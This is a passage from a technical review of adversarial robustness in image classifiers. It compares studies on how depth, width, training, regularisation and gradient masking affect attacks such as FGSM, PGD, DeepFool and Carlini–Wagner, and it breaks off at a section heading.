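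Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that robustness requires a network large enough to learn a more complicated decision boundary. On digits, their smallest networks could learn from clean images, but under PGD training gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, they compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
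|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | Narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The wide network was more accurate in every test, but after adversarial training its lead was 8 points on clean images and only 2 under PGD. Under PGD it kept 52% of its clean accuracy, compared with 55% for the narrow network. The wide network would therefore look better in a study that reported accuracy under attack, but slightly worse in one that reported attack success rates on correctly classified images.

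### Older ImageNet tests compared different families

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) searched for the smallest changes that fooled 18 ImageNet networks. They used Carlini–Wagner for L2 and an iterative version of FGSM for L∞. Smaller changes were generally enough to fool the more accurate networks, but within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, fooling deeper networks took slightly larger L∞ changes.

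These findings are compatible because newer families tended to be both deeper and more accurate. AlexNet and ResNet-152 each have about 60 million parameters, but AlexNet has 8 layers and 57% clean accuracy, while ResNet-152 has 152 layers and 78%. Comparing the two could make depth look harmful even if adding layers to a ResNet helps slightly.

Image size varied too. Su and colleagues list three MobileNets as having 128, 160 and 224 layers, but in MobileNet names those numbers are the width of the input image in pixels.

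The study also found that Carlini–Wagner almost never succeeded against one MobileNet when the confidence setting κ was 40, even though that network was among the easiest to fool by the size of the change needed. This setting requires the wrong class's logit to lead by 40, which is harder on some networks than on others because their logits differ in scale. With κ at zero, the attack succeeded almost every time on nearly all the models.

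*Depth, Breadth, and Complexity* (Juraev, Abdukhamidov and colleagues, 2022) tested PGD on 12 pretrained ImageNet networks from the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families. The attack succeeded less often on networks with more layers. The paper gives no budget, so it is unclear whether the deeper networks would keep this advantage against a stronger attack.

When the researchers moved from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, success rates fell sharply for every white-box attack except Carlini–Wagner. They attribute the drop to the smaller number of classes, but the images were also smaller, and they had trained the CIFAR networks themselves. Carlini–Wagner may have been the exception because it has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

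*From Attack to Defense*, a follow-up by Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024), found middle-sized networks more robust than small or large ones. It used only black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees a model's outputs but not its weights, and measured how much each attack altered an image's visible structure, with zero meaning no change. Under HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted labels, the average change was 0.024 for VGG-19 (144 million parameters) and 0.028 for MobileNetV2 (3.5 million), while Xception (23 million) needed 0.083.

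The size groups are questionable, however. The researchers class DenseNet as "heavy-weight", but by their own count it has 14 million parameters, and two of their three "middle-weight" networks have more. DenseNet was one of the most robust networks, so moving it to the middle group would strengthen the case for middle-sized models on ImageNet. On the CIFAR datasets, two of the three attacks needed the largest image changes to fool the lightest networks. Within a family, deeper networks were generally more robust, though not on CIFAR-100.

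### Sixteen attacks on four networks

For *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning* (2021), Jung, Akhtar and Hassan ran 16 versions of seven attacks on four ImageNet networks. They used 1,000 images that all four networks classified correctly, so differences in success rate could not come from mistakes on the clean images. These are the success rates for the attacks most relevant here, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 for FGSM and PGD.

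| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | MobileNet | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | 97.7% | 92.4% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 32.0 points |
| PGD, L∞ | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 98.2% | 93.9% | 94.3% | 98.9% | 5.0 points |
| DeepFool, L2 | 90.9% | 87.6% | 80.5% | 96.9% | 16.4 points |

Jung, Akhtar and Hassan concluded that lightweight networks are more vulnerable and that Inception-v3's complexity makes it more robust. Across the 16 attacks, the average success rate was 99.1% on MobileNet and 89.3% on Inception-v3. But the three single-step attacks account for two-thirds of that gap. PGD fooled all four networks on at least 99.9% of the images, so Inception-v3 resisted FGSM mostly because FGSM takes only one step.

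PGD was the most even attack here because its budget was large enough to fool every model. A smaller budget might have separated them.

On Inception-v3, DeepFool missed 19.5% of the images in L2, although PGD found small harmful changes for nearly all of them. DeepFool considered only ten of the 1,000 classes, which may be one reason.

Inception-v3 also received larger images, 299 pixels wide instead of 224. This is unlikely to explain its resistance to FGSM in L∞, because the same ε on more pixels usually makes an attack stronger. Parameter count doesn't explain it either, since VGG-16 has nearly six times as many parameters as Inception-v3.

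### The benefit of depth can disappear at a larger budget

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) came closer to isolating depth. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues trained small vision transformers with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention layers determine how much each patch draws on the others. These models used differential attention, which computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts a fraction of one from the other to remove shared noise.

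PGD at ε = 1/255 changed the label on 85% of CIFAR-10 images when the network had one layer. At that budget, the success rates of PGD and AutoAttack fell as the researchers added layers. At 4/255, both attacks had high success rates at every depth. The pattern also held when the researchers gave PGD three random starts per image.

Deeper models still had an advantage under Carlini–Wagner, which needed larger L2 changes to reach 100% success against them. These results could be consistent if, for example, a shallow network's images needed changes between 0.2/255 and 0.8/255, and a deep network's needed changes between 0.5/255 and 3/255.

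| Budget | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/255 | No images fooled | No images fooled |
| 1/255 | All images fooled | Some images fooled |
| 4/255 | All images fooled | All images fooled |

The deep network is harder to fool throughout, but a fixed-budget attack shows this only at some values of ε. Raising ε can therefore make an advantage appear or disappear. On digits, *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* found that depth helped small fully connected networks only at the larger budgets.

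Takahashi and colleagues explain their result by noise cancellation. Suppose each layer can multiply the size of a perturbation by at most 0.9 after cancellation. Twelve layers would shrink it to at most 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 of its original size. If the factor were 1.1, the limit would grow to about 3.1 times the original size. Their analysis assumes small perturbations, which is consistent with the loss of protection at larger budgets. They attribute the benefit to differential attention, so ordinary transformers may not share it.

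### Larger models cope better with colour changes and masks

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters on ImageNet classification. They averaged success rates over six categories of altered image:

- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- geometric masks in an earlier, simpler design
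- geometric masks in a more flexible design
- manipulated objects
- common corruptions from a standard test set
- artistic renditions and other changes of style.

The average success rate followed the formula

success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters),

so a tenfold increase in size lowered it by about 13 points. For ResNet-50, with 25.6 million parameters, the formula gives 42%. For DINOv2-G, with 1.14 billion, it gives 20%, but the measured rate was only 10.3%. DINOv2-G learned from a carefully selected collection of images, and the researchers think that data quality and architecture matter as well as size.

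None of these attacks used gradients or limited the size of the change, so the result provides little evidence about FGSM, PGD, DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner. Zimmerli and colleagues call for tests with gradient-based attacks. The models also differed in pretraining and architecture, and the larger ones tended to have more training data. In a formula that combined model size and data, size still accounted for nearly all the benefit, but its effect could not be separated from that of architecture.

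By contrast, *NIC-RobustBench* (2025), a study of networks that compress images, found that attacks tended to work better on larger networks, with a rank correlation of 0.724. These networks do not classify anything, and the smaller ones often blur images, which may erase the perturbation.

### The most robust architecture changed with the task

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues compared four architectures on three tasks: identifying vegetable seeds, food and the AI generator that made a picture. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels wide, and trained a separate network for each size. They also tested adversarial training, JPEG compression and removing noise from the input as defences.

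They ran PGD with a perturbation budget too large to constrain it and stopped it when the predicted label changed. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

ResNet-50 was the most robust model on the food task at every image size and on the seeds task at three of the four sizes. On the generator task, the most robust models were MobileNet at the two smaller sizes, EfficientNet at 256 pixels, and a model built on CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model, at 400 pixels. Eleven of the 12 winners were adversarially trained, while the CLIP model used JPEG compression instead.

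Architecture seems to have mattered partly because some networks gained more from adversarial training than others. On food pictures 64 pixels wide, the change needed to fool each of the three convolutional networks after ordinary training was nearly the same, between 0.0000115 and 0.0000135. Adversarial training increased the required change about 23-fold for ResNet-50 but less than fourfold for MobileNet and EfficientNet. Comparing only the networks with ordinary training would have missed most of ResNet-50's advantage.

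Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that larger images are easier to attack, but this depends on how perturbation size is measured. The L2 size of a perturbation is the square root of the product of the mean squared change and the number of pixel values. This formula gives these results for the most robust network in each case.

| Task | Image width | Mean squared change | Equivalent L2 size |
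|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 64 | 0.000316 | 2.0 |
| Food | 400 | 0.0000568 | 5.2 |
| Generator | 64 | 0.0000711 | 0.9 |
| Generator | 400 | 0.00000308 | 1.2 |

The change per pixel value fell as the images grew, but the total L2 change rose. An attack with a fixed L2 budget could therefore make the networks with larger inputs look more robust, while an attack that limits the average change per pixel would make them look less robust.

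### How the experiments differed

"Ordinary" training in the table includes pretrained networks that had no adversarial training.

| Study | Models | Attacks | Budget | Training | Measure | More robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | Narrow and wide ResNets | FGSM, PGD | 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, adversarial | Accuracy | Wide |
| Su and colleagues (2018) | 18 ImageNet networks | FGSM, iterative FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and a variant | Smallest that worked, for the size results | Ordinary | Size of change, success rate | Less accurate overall, slightly deeper within some families |
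| Jung, Akhtar and Hassan (2021) | Four ImageNet networks | 16, including FGSM, PGD and DeepFool | 8/255 in L∞, none for DeepFool | Ordinary | Success rate | Inception-v3 |
| Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) | Five-layer network, ResNet-8 to ResNet-50 | FGSM, PGD | 0.1 to 10, probably in 255ths | Ordinary, adversarial | Accuracy | Mostly shallow, but ResNet-50 on OCT after adversarial training |
| Juraev and colleagues (2022) | 12 networks from three families | PGD for the depth test | Not given | Ordinary | Number of successes | Deeper |
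| Juraev and colleagues (2024) | Networks with 2 to 144 million parameters | Black-box attacks | Varied by attack | Mainly ordinary | Structural change to the image | Middle-sized on ImageNet |
| Takahashi and colleagues (2025) | Transformers with 1 to 12 layers | PGD, AutoAttack, Carlini–Wagner | 1/255 and 4/255, none for Carlini–Wagner | Ordinary | Success rate, size of change | Deeper at 1/255, little difference at 4/255 |
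| Zimmerli and colleagues (2025) | 36 models from many families | Six categories without gradients | None | Various | Average success rate | Larger |
| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) | Four architectures | PGD | No effective limit | Ordinary, adversarial, two other defences | Mean squared change for 90% success | Varied by task |

The transformer experiment is the best evidence about depth because its models share an architecture family, image size and training method, but adding layers to them also adds parameters. The earlier comparison of small network designs avoids that problem by using equal parameter counts, but it covers a much narrower range of depths. A stronger test would vary depth while adjusting width to keep the parameter count constant, retrain each network several times, and report the smallest perturbations that fool it, so that the result would not depend on a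 single perturbation budget.

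## How models differ in gradient size and curvature

Even a perfect attack would need larger changes to fool some models than others. The size needed depends on how far the correct class's score exceeds the next highest, how fast that margin shrinks as the image changes, and how much that rate varies. Theorists have linked these properties to input size, network depth and initial weights. In measurements on two large trained networks, however, the training method affected the decision boundary far more than the architecture did.

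### The logit gap divided by its gradient

Let f(x) be the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong logit. If f is nearly linear around the image, then

distance to the boundary ≈ f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖.

For two classes, this is the length of DeepFool's first step. In L2, the divisor ‖∇f‖ is the gradient's ordinary length. In L∞, it is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, because the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount at once.

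Suppose that two digit classifiers are equally accurate and that these invented figures are typical of their images.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Logit gap | 4 | 10 |
| Length of the gap's gradient | 8 | 40 |
| Pixels that share the gradient equally | 784 | 49 |
| Sum of the gradient's absolute entries | 224 | 280 |
| Estimated L2 distance | 0.5 | 0.25 |
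| Estimated L∞ distance | 0.018 | 0.036 |

Model B gives the correct class a bigger lead than model A does, but that lead shrinks five times as fast, so an L2 change half as large is enough to fool it. Model B is harder to fool in L∞, because only 49 pixels affect it and the L∞ limit prevents the attacker from changing those pixels more to make up for the other 735. At an L∞ budget of 0.025, a perfect attack would fool A but not B. A perfect L∞ version of PGD and a perfect L2 version of Carlini–Wagner could therefore rank the two models' robustness differently, and each ranking would be correct for its own norm.

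The length of the loss gradient can be a misleading measure of sensitivity. In a two-class model, it equals the length of f's gradient multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. This is about 0.14 for model A and 0.002 for model B, which makes A look about 80 times as sensitive. But most of the difference comes from B's confidence, and B is easier to fool in L2.

Yang, Han and Zhang (2020) found some direct evidence that the ratio of gap to gradient is useful. In *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, they studied models that can give one input several labels. To find out how many labels an attacker could flip within a budget, they repeatedly chose a label with one of the smallest ratios and attacked it. This flipped about as many labels as a much slower search that ran a trial attack on every remaining label.

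### More inputs, larger total effect

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that a wide class of untrained networks becomes more vulnerable in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input values. The idea is easiest to see with a single output unit connected to every pixel. Developers usually start such a unit with random weights of typical size 1/√d, so that its output doesn't grow with the number of inputs. An L∞ attacker can make all d contributions push the same way, which changes the output by about

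ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

That is 28ε for an MNIST image with 784 values, about 55ε for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072, and about 388ε for a colour photograph 224 pixels wide. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d itself, but they held the typical weight fixed as the input grew.

The theorem extends this to networks with many layers, fully connected or convolutional, and gives the same √d whatever the depth or width. It assumes that:

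- hidden units use ReLU, and each passes on half of its inputs regardless of the weights
- the starting weights are independent and average zero, with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit (a scheme called He initialisation)
- every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output, which is only approximately true of convolutional networks near the edges of the image.

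Training breaks the assumptions about the weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels wide to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, then trained networks with the same number of parameters for each size. The sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries still grew in proportion to √d, and PGD fooled the networks more often as image size increased. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Copying pixels adds no information, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks rather than the images.

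Adversarial training with PGD weakened the effect of image size and eventually removed it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. This may explain why image size mattered less than the √d rule predicts for the most robust food classifiers in the previous section, all of which were adversarially trained. Going from images 64 pixels wide to 400 should have made the typical change per pixel 6.25 times smaller, but it became only about 2.4 times smaller.

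The √d result also weakens image size as a possible explanation for VGG11's resistance to Carlini–Wagner in the experiment by Zarras et al. The earlier calculation assumed that enlarging an image to eight times its width makes the gradient eight times shorter, so the attack needs a much larger c. In the networks studied by Simon-Gabriel et al., the gradient's length would have stayed about the same if its entries were similar in size. If VGG11 behaved like those networks, image size is a less likely cause of the attack's failures, but the short search remains a likely one.

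The theorem supports only part of elShehaby and Matrawy's explanation of their results on traffic data. At the same L∞ budget, a digit network with 784 inputs should start out about three times as vulnerable as a traffic network with 78. But the theorem does not explain why extra layers should make the traffic network so much weaker.

### Depth can help or hurt, depending on the starting weights

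Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, analysed fully connected ReLU networks in what theorists call lazy training, where the weights barely move from their starting values. They measured how much a small random change to the input alters the outputs on average. With He initialisation, the change per unit of perturbation is at most a constant times

√(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d),

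where L is the number of layers, m the width, d the number of inputs and o the number of outputs. LeCun initialisation is an older scheme that halves the variance of the starting weights. It multiplies this limit by (1/√2)^(L−2), which is 1/16 for ten layers.

For digits, with 784 inputs and ten outputs, the formula gives these values if the unknown constant is 1.

| Layers | Width 512, He | Width 512, LeCun | Width 16,384, He | Width 16,384, LeCun |
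|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.007 |

At a width of 16,384, adding layers doesn't change the upper limit on a network's sensitivity under He initialisation, and lowers it under LeCun. At a width of 512, the limit is higher for ten layers than for two under either scheme. The first term of the limit rises with width until the width is half the cube of the depth (32 units for four layers, 500 for ten), then fades. A network may be far less sensitive than its limit.

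Zhu and colleagues then trained networks on MNIST with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 16,384 units per layer. Sensitivity rose with depth under He initialisation and fell under LeCun initialisation. At every depth, it first rose with width and then fell. They also studied two-layer networks whose weights moved a long way during training, where sensitivity only fell as width increased.

The benefit of depth under LeCun initialisation may not make a network harder to fool. The networks in this analysis have no bias terms, so multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same number. He weights are LeCun weights multiplied by √2, so before training the two versions of a network have the same decision boundaries at any depth. The LeCun version's outputs change less, but its logit gaps are smaller by the same factor. Training could create a real difference,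 but Zhu and colleagues did not divide the change in output by the logit gap.

The measure also uses random changes, which do far less damage than the worst ones. The analysis is a good reason to report the initialisation and width in any experiment on depth, but it can't be used to predict whether a deeper network will be harder to fool with DeepFool or PGD.

### Stronger regularisation made models harder to fool

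Regularisation penalises complexity during training, often by discouraging large weights. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) trained weakly and strongly regularised versions of five kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The five included logistic regression, support vector machines (which place the boundary as far as possible from the training examples) and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Both versions of the neural network had the same depth, width and parameter count, so "complexity" here refers to how weakly the model was regularised, not to its size.

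They attacked each model with an iterative attack similar to PGD, using a fixed budget measured in L2 distance. For all five kinds of model, the strongly regularised version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under attack. The result held over ten splits of the data. It also held on Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app, up to 30 out of 5,000.

Gradient size was a useful guide to vulnerability only among classifiers of the same kind. The weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the models but was not the easiest to fool. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes between learning algorithms. Different algorithms produce scores on different scales, and in the distance estimate a steep gradient matters less if the gap is also large.

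Yang and colleagues found a similar trend with a different form of regularisation. Their penalty pushes the weight matrix towards low rank, which makes the scores for all the labels depend on only a few combinations of inputs. On Inception-v3 they applied it only to the last layer. As they strengthened the penalty, PGD flipped fewer labels on all four datasets. The penalty had more effect than adversarial training, but it also lowered accuracy on clean data. They ran Carlini–Wagner on only one dataset, of stalking apps, so the evidence for the trend comes mainly from PGD.

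Yang and colleagues did not measure input gradients, so it is unclear whether smaller gradients caused the improvement. Their theory gives an upper bound on how much an attack can raise the loss, using the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. A low-rank penalty can shrink the last factor in that product, but the distance to the decision boundary still depends on the logit gap.

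### Curvature separates the attacks

Dividing the gap by the size of the gradient gives the exact distance to the decision boundary only if f is linear. Suppose f starts at 1 with a slope of −1 along the line the attacker follows. The estimated distance is then 1, regardless of how f curves farther along the line.

| f after moving t | True distance | DeepFool's change | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
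| 1 − t | 1 | 1.02 | 2% |
| 1 − t + 0.2t² | 1.38 | 1.41 | 2% |
| 1 − t − 0.5t² | 0.73 | 1.02 | 39% |

In the second case the slope weakens along the way, so DeepFool's first step falls short and later steps correct it. In the third case the slope steepens, so the first step goes well past the boundary. DeepFool then stops without going back, because the label has changed. The direction of the step can also matter, as in the earlier example where DeepFool reached the boundary at 45 degrees.

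FGSM and PGD also require different L∞ budgets in that example, f = 1 − a − ab. The gradient with respect to b is zero on the clean image, so FGSM changes only a and needs a budget of 1. After PGD's first step changes a, the gradient with respect to b is no longer zero, so PGD changes b too and succeeds with a budget of about 0.62. Without the term ab, the function would be linear and both attacks would need a budget of 1.

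Comparing the results of two well-run attacks can help show how a model behaves. If FGSM does nearly as much damage as PGD, the loss is probably close to linear over that distance. If DeepFool's changes are much larger than Carlini–Wagner's, the boundary is probably curved. Rony and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this idea, since the size gap between the two attacks' changes was much larger on the deeper network. But they did not measure curvature, and a fault in the DeepFool software could have had the same effect. A better test would measure curvature and run all four attacks on the same set of networks.

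Gradient size seems to explain most of the damage at small budgets, while curvature becomes more important at larger ones. At an L∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, a little over 1/255, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could predict a network's vulnerability almost perfectly from its average gradient size. This held whether they had trained the network with one-step attacks, PGD or a direct penalty on gradients. Jung and colleagues likewise found that the size of the derivatives is a good guide to vulnerability only at small budgets.

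### Training changed the boundary more than architecture did

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, directly measured the decision boundaries of two large residual networks, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16. For each design, they compared a CIFAR-10 network trained normally with one trained adversarially at an L2 budget of 0.5.

They started from 100 images the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that altered the label, then for the smallest one at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50 directions. These are the accuracies ResNet-50 would have if an attacker used only the first direction, or only the tenth.

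| L2 size | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarial, first | Adversarial, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A change of 0.25 in the tenth direction was enough to fool the ordinary network on nearly nine in ten of the images. The decision boundary was close in many directions, so different attacks can succeed by following different ones. It also stayed fairly close between those directions, which contradicts the idea that harmful changes are rare, isolated points.

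Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the inputs and flattened it. Paiton and colleagues measured its flatness by calculating its principal curvatures, which describe how sharply it bends in each direction. On CIFAR-10 the boundary is a surface in a 3,072-dimensional space, so it has 3,071 principal curvatures at every point. The boundary bent more in the directions their attack found than in random ones, so attacks tend to move in directions where a linear approximation is least reliable.

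Switching between ResNet-50 and WideResNet made much less difference. Their boundaries were about equally far from the images with ordinary training. WideResNet's were further away with adversarial training, but Paiton and colleagues note that the two models' adversarial training settings also differed. The curvature results were similar for both architectures, although the WideResNet measurements covered only ten images.

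This is strong evidence that training can matter more than the choice between two large residual networks. It doesn't show that architecture is unimportant in general, because the study included no shallow networks, transformers or networks without residual connections. LeNet and VGG11 could easily differ more than these two designs did. The study also used only one trained copy of each CIFAR-10 network, but five retrained copies of the team's MNIST networks gave similar results.

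The flattening is consistent with the near-perfect agreement between FGSM and PGD rankings after adversarial training. However, Durgule's tests on clothing classifiers showed that stronger adversarial training does not always make the loss straighter. Both findings can be true because Durgule followed the loss along PGD's path and compared two strengths of adversarial training, whereas Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary and compared adversarial with ordinary training.

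### Evidence on individual components

The evidence is strongest for average pooling. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, in an untrained network, averaging non-overlapping groups of *a* values divides the length of the logit gradients by √*a*. Three layers of 2 × 2 pooling, where *a* = 4, should therefore make the gradients eight times shorter.

To test this, they trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks with each of three ways of shrinking the image: average pooling, max pooling and convolutions that skip positions. Clean accuracies were very similar, but the networks with average pooling were more robust than the others. The benefit was smaller than the theory predicted because training made these networks' gradients about ten times larger, for reasons the researchers did not know.

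Max pooling gave no such protection. This counts against one reason Zarras et al. gave for LeNet's resistance to FGSM and PGD, that its max pooling removes noise. It isn't a direct test of LeNet, but it would be easy to run one by replacing LeNet's max pooling with average pooling and repeating the attacks.

The evidence on activation functions is mixed. Paiton and colleagues replaced ReLU with ELU because ReLU is made of straight pieces and so has no smooth curvature to measure. The switch had little effect on accuracy, with or without an attack. But in elShehaby and Matrawy's traffic study, attacks succeeded less often against ReLU networks than against ELU networks. The effect may depend on the data or the attack, or it may come from the gradient masking that elShehaby and Matrawy suspected.

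These studies leave the effect of skip connections largely untested. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem does not cover them, and both of Paiton and colleagues' architectures have them. Zarras et al. credited residual connections for some of MobileNetV2's behaviour without comparing it with a version without them. A researcher could compare designs from the collection of 6,466 that differ only in whether one edge of the cell is a skip connection. This would be only a partial test, because every network would still contain the fixed residual blocks.

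Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard average and spread during training, has the same problem. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used it in all the networks in their pooling experiment, so they did not measure its effect. The separable convolutions that Zarras et al. also credited in MobileNetV2 need a similar comparison. Because the training run alone can alter the gradients, each test should retrain the network several times with and without the component and report the smallest changes that fool it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training a network after its test loss stopped improving raised its accuracy slightly but made it much easier to fool.

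## How a model can make an attack fail without being robust

A model can keep its accuracy under attack even though a tiny perturbation would fool it. One common cause is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are zero, wrong or valid over too short a distance to guide the attack's search. Poor settings or bugs in the attack can have the same effect. These problems affect some attacks more than others, so an attack can look inconsistent across models that are all easy to fool.

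### Very confident models can erase the gradient

FGSM and PGD usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which shrinks as a model becomes more confident. In a two-class model, let Δ be the correct class's logit minus the wrong one's. Softmax gives the wrong class a probability of

p = e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ))

and the correct class a probability of 1 − p. The loss is −log(1 − p), and its input gradient is

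p · ∇Z_wrong + ((1 − p) − 1) · ∇Z_correct,

where Z stands for a logit. The second coefficient equals −p, so the two terms should have equal weight. But a computer first rounds 1 − p to the nearest number it can store, then subtracts 1.

If Δ is 20, p is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computer rounds 1 − p to exactly 1 and the correct class's term becomes zero. The wrong class's term stays above zero, because 32-bit arithmetic can store positive numbers much smaller than p.

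FGSM and the L∞ version of PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does not weaken them. But losing a term from the gradient can reverse a sign. For example, if brightening a pixel raises the wrong logit at a rate of 1 and the correct logit at a rate of 3, the attacker should darken the pixel. If only the wrong logit's term remains, the gradient is positive, so the attack brightens the pixel and makes the model more confident in the correct class.

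The correct class's term rounds to zero once Δ passes about 17, and p also rounds to zero once Δ passes about 104 (or about 87 on hardware that treats the very smallest numbers as zero). FGSM then returns the clean image, and PGD cannot leave its starting point. Researchers call this saturation.

Carlini and Wagner's logit penalty avoids softmax saturation. Until the label changes, the penalty's gradient is ∇Z_correct − ∇Z_wrong, with coefficients of 1 and −1 however large the logit gap Δ becomes. PGD can use the same gap in place of cross-entropy. DeepFool also uses logits, so softmax saturation need not affect it.

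### Saturation on ballots and photographs

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (*Busting the Paper Ballot*, 2025) found saturation in ordinary networks that distinguish filled bubbles on ballots from empty ones. A ResNet-20 produced a zero gradient for an image with a logit gap of 97.8, but not for a similar image with a gap of 36.6. When the team trained a ResNet-20 only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, all 1,000 images they tested gave a zero gradient at PGD's first step.

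They also ran Auto-PGD on six models, once with cross-entropy and once with a logit loss. For the models trained on clear marks, the table shows accuracy on the images each model originally classified correctly.

| Model | Parameters | Cross-entropy, ε = 64/255 | Logit loss, ε = 64/255 | Cross-entropy, ε = 1 | Logit loss, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 2,001 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0% | 0% |
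| Three-layer convolutional network | 28,818 | 100% | 58.4% | 50% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | 568,033 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 14.7 million | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Twins transformer | 56 million | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT transformer | 57 million | 50.1% | 50.1% | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 1, an attacker can replace any image with any other, so every model should fail. Accuracy fell by anywhere from 0 to 100 points when the attack used cross-entropy, but always by 100 points when it used the logit loss. The inconsistency therefore came from how the attack computed its gradient, and it did not follow model size.

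*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 with a defence called neural level sets had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. It kept 79.1% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy loss, but only 40.1% with the logit loss.

Their analysis compares the rounding error with the size of the gradient term that closes the gap between the two highest logits. To keep that term large, they rescale the logits before each step so that the gap equals a chosen value, t. For an unsuccessful attack on a two-class model, the best t is the one that maximises

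t / (1 + eᵗ),

which is about 1.28. The wrong class then has a probability of about 22%, far too large to vanish through rounding.

The plain logit loss is sometimes weaker than cross-entropy: it left slightly higher accuracy on all five MNIST models and on several of the CIFAR-10 models. Yu and colleagues suggest that it loses useful information by ignoring some of the logits. Their rescaled loss reduced accuracy more than cross-entropy did on every CIFAR-10 model, usually by 2 or 3 points in L∞.

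Rounding may not explain those smaller gains. At a logit gap of 3, for example, p is about 5%, which 32-bit arithmetic stores to about seven digits. Rescaling also changes how much weight the attack gives to each wrong class, which could help even when rounding does no harm.

### Some models have no useful gradient

Decision trees, such as those in the XGBoost model described earlier, have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but crossing one of their thresholds can still change the label. The same is true of a quantised network that rounds the values passing between its layers. Rounding only the weights does not have this effect, because the output can still respond to small changes in the input.

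*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which an undefended network is given an extra layer that rounds its logits very finely. This layer would make the network's gradients zero or undefined, but an attacker could still estimate the slope by comparing the outputs at two nearby inputs, or could just remove the layer.

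Athalye and colleagues developed another way to attack models with such layers, which applies the rounding when computing the prediction but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on broken or misleading gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

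### Why k-winners-take-all layers hurt DeepFool most

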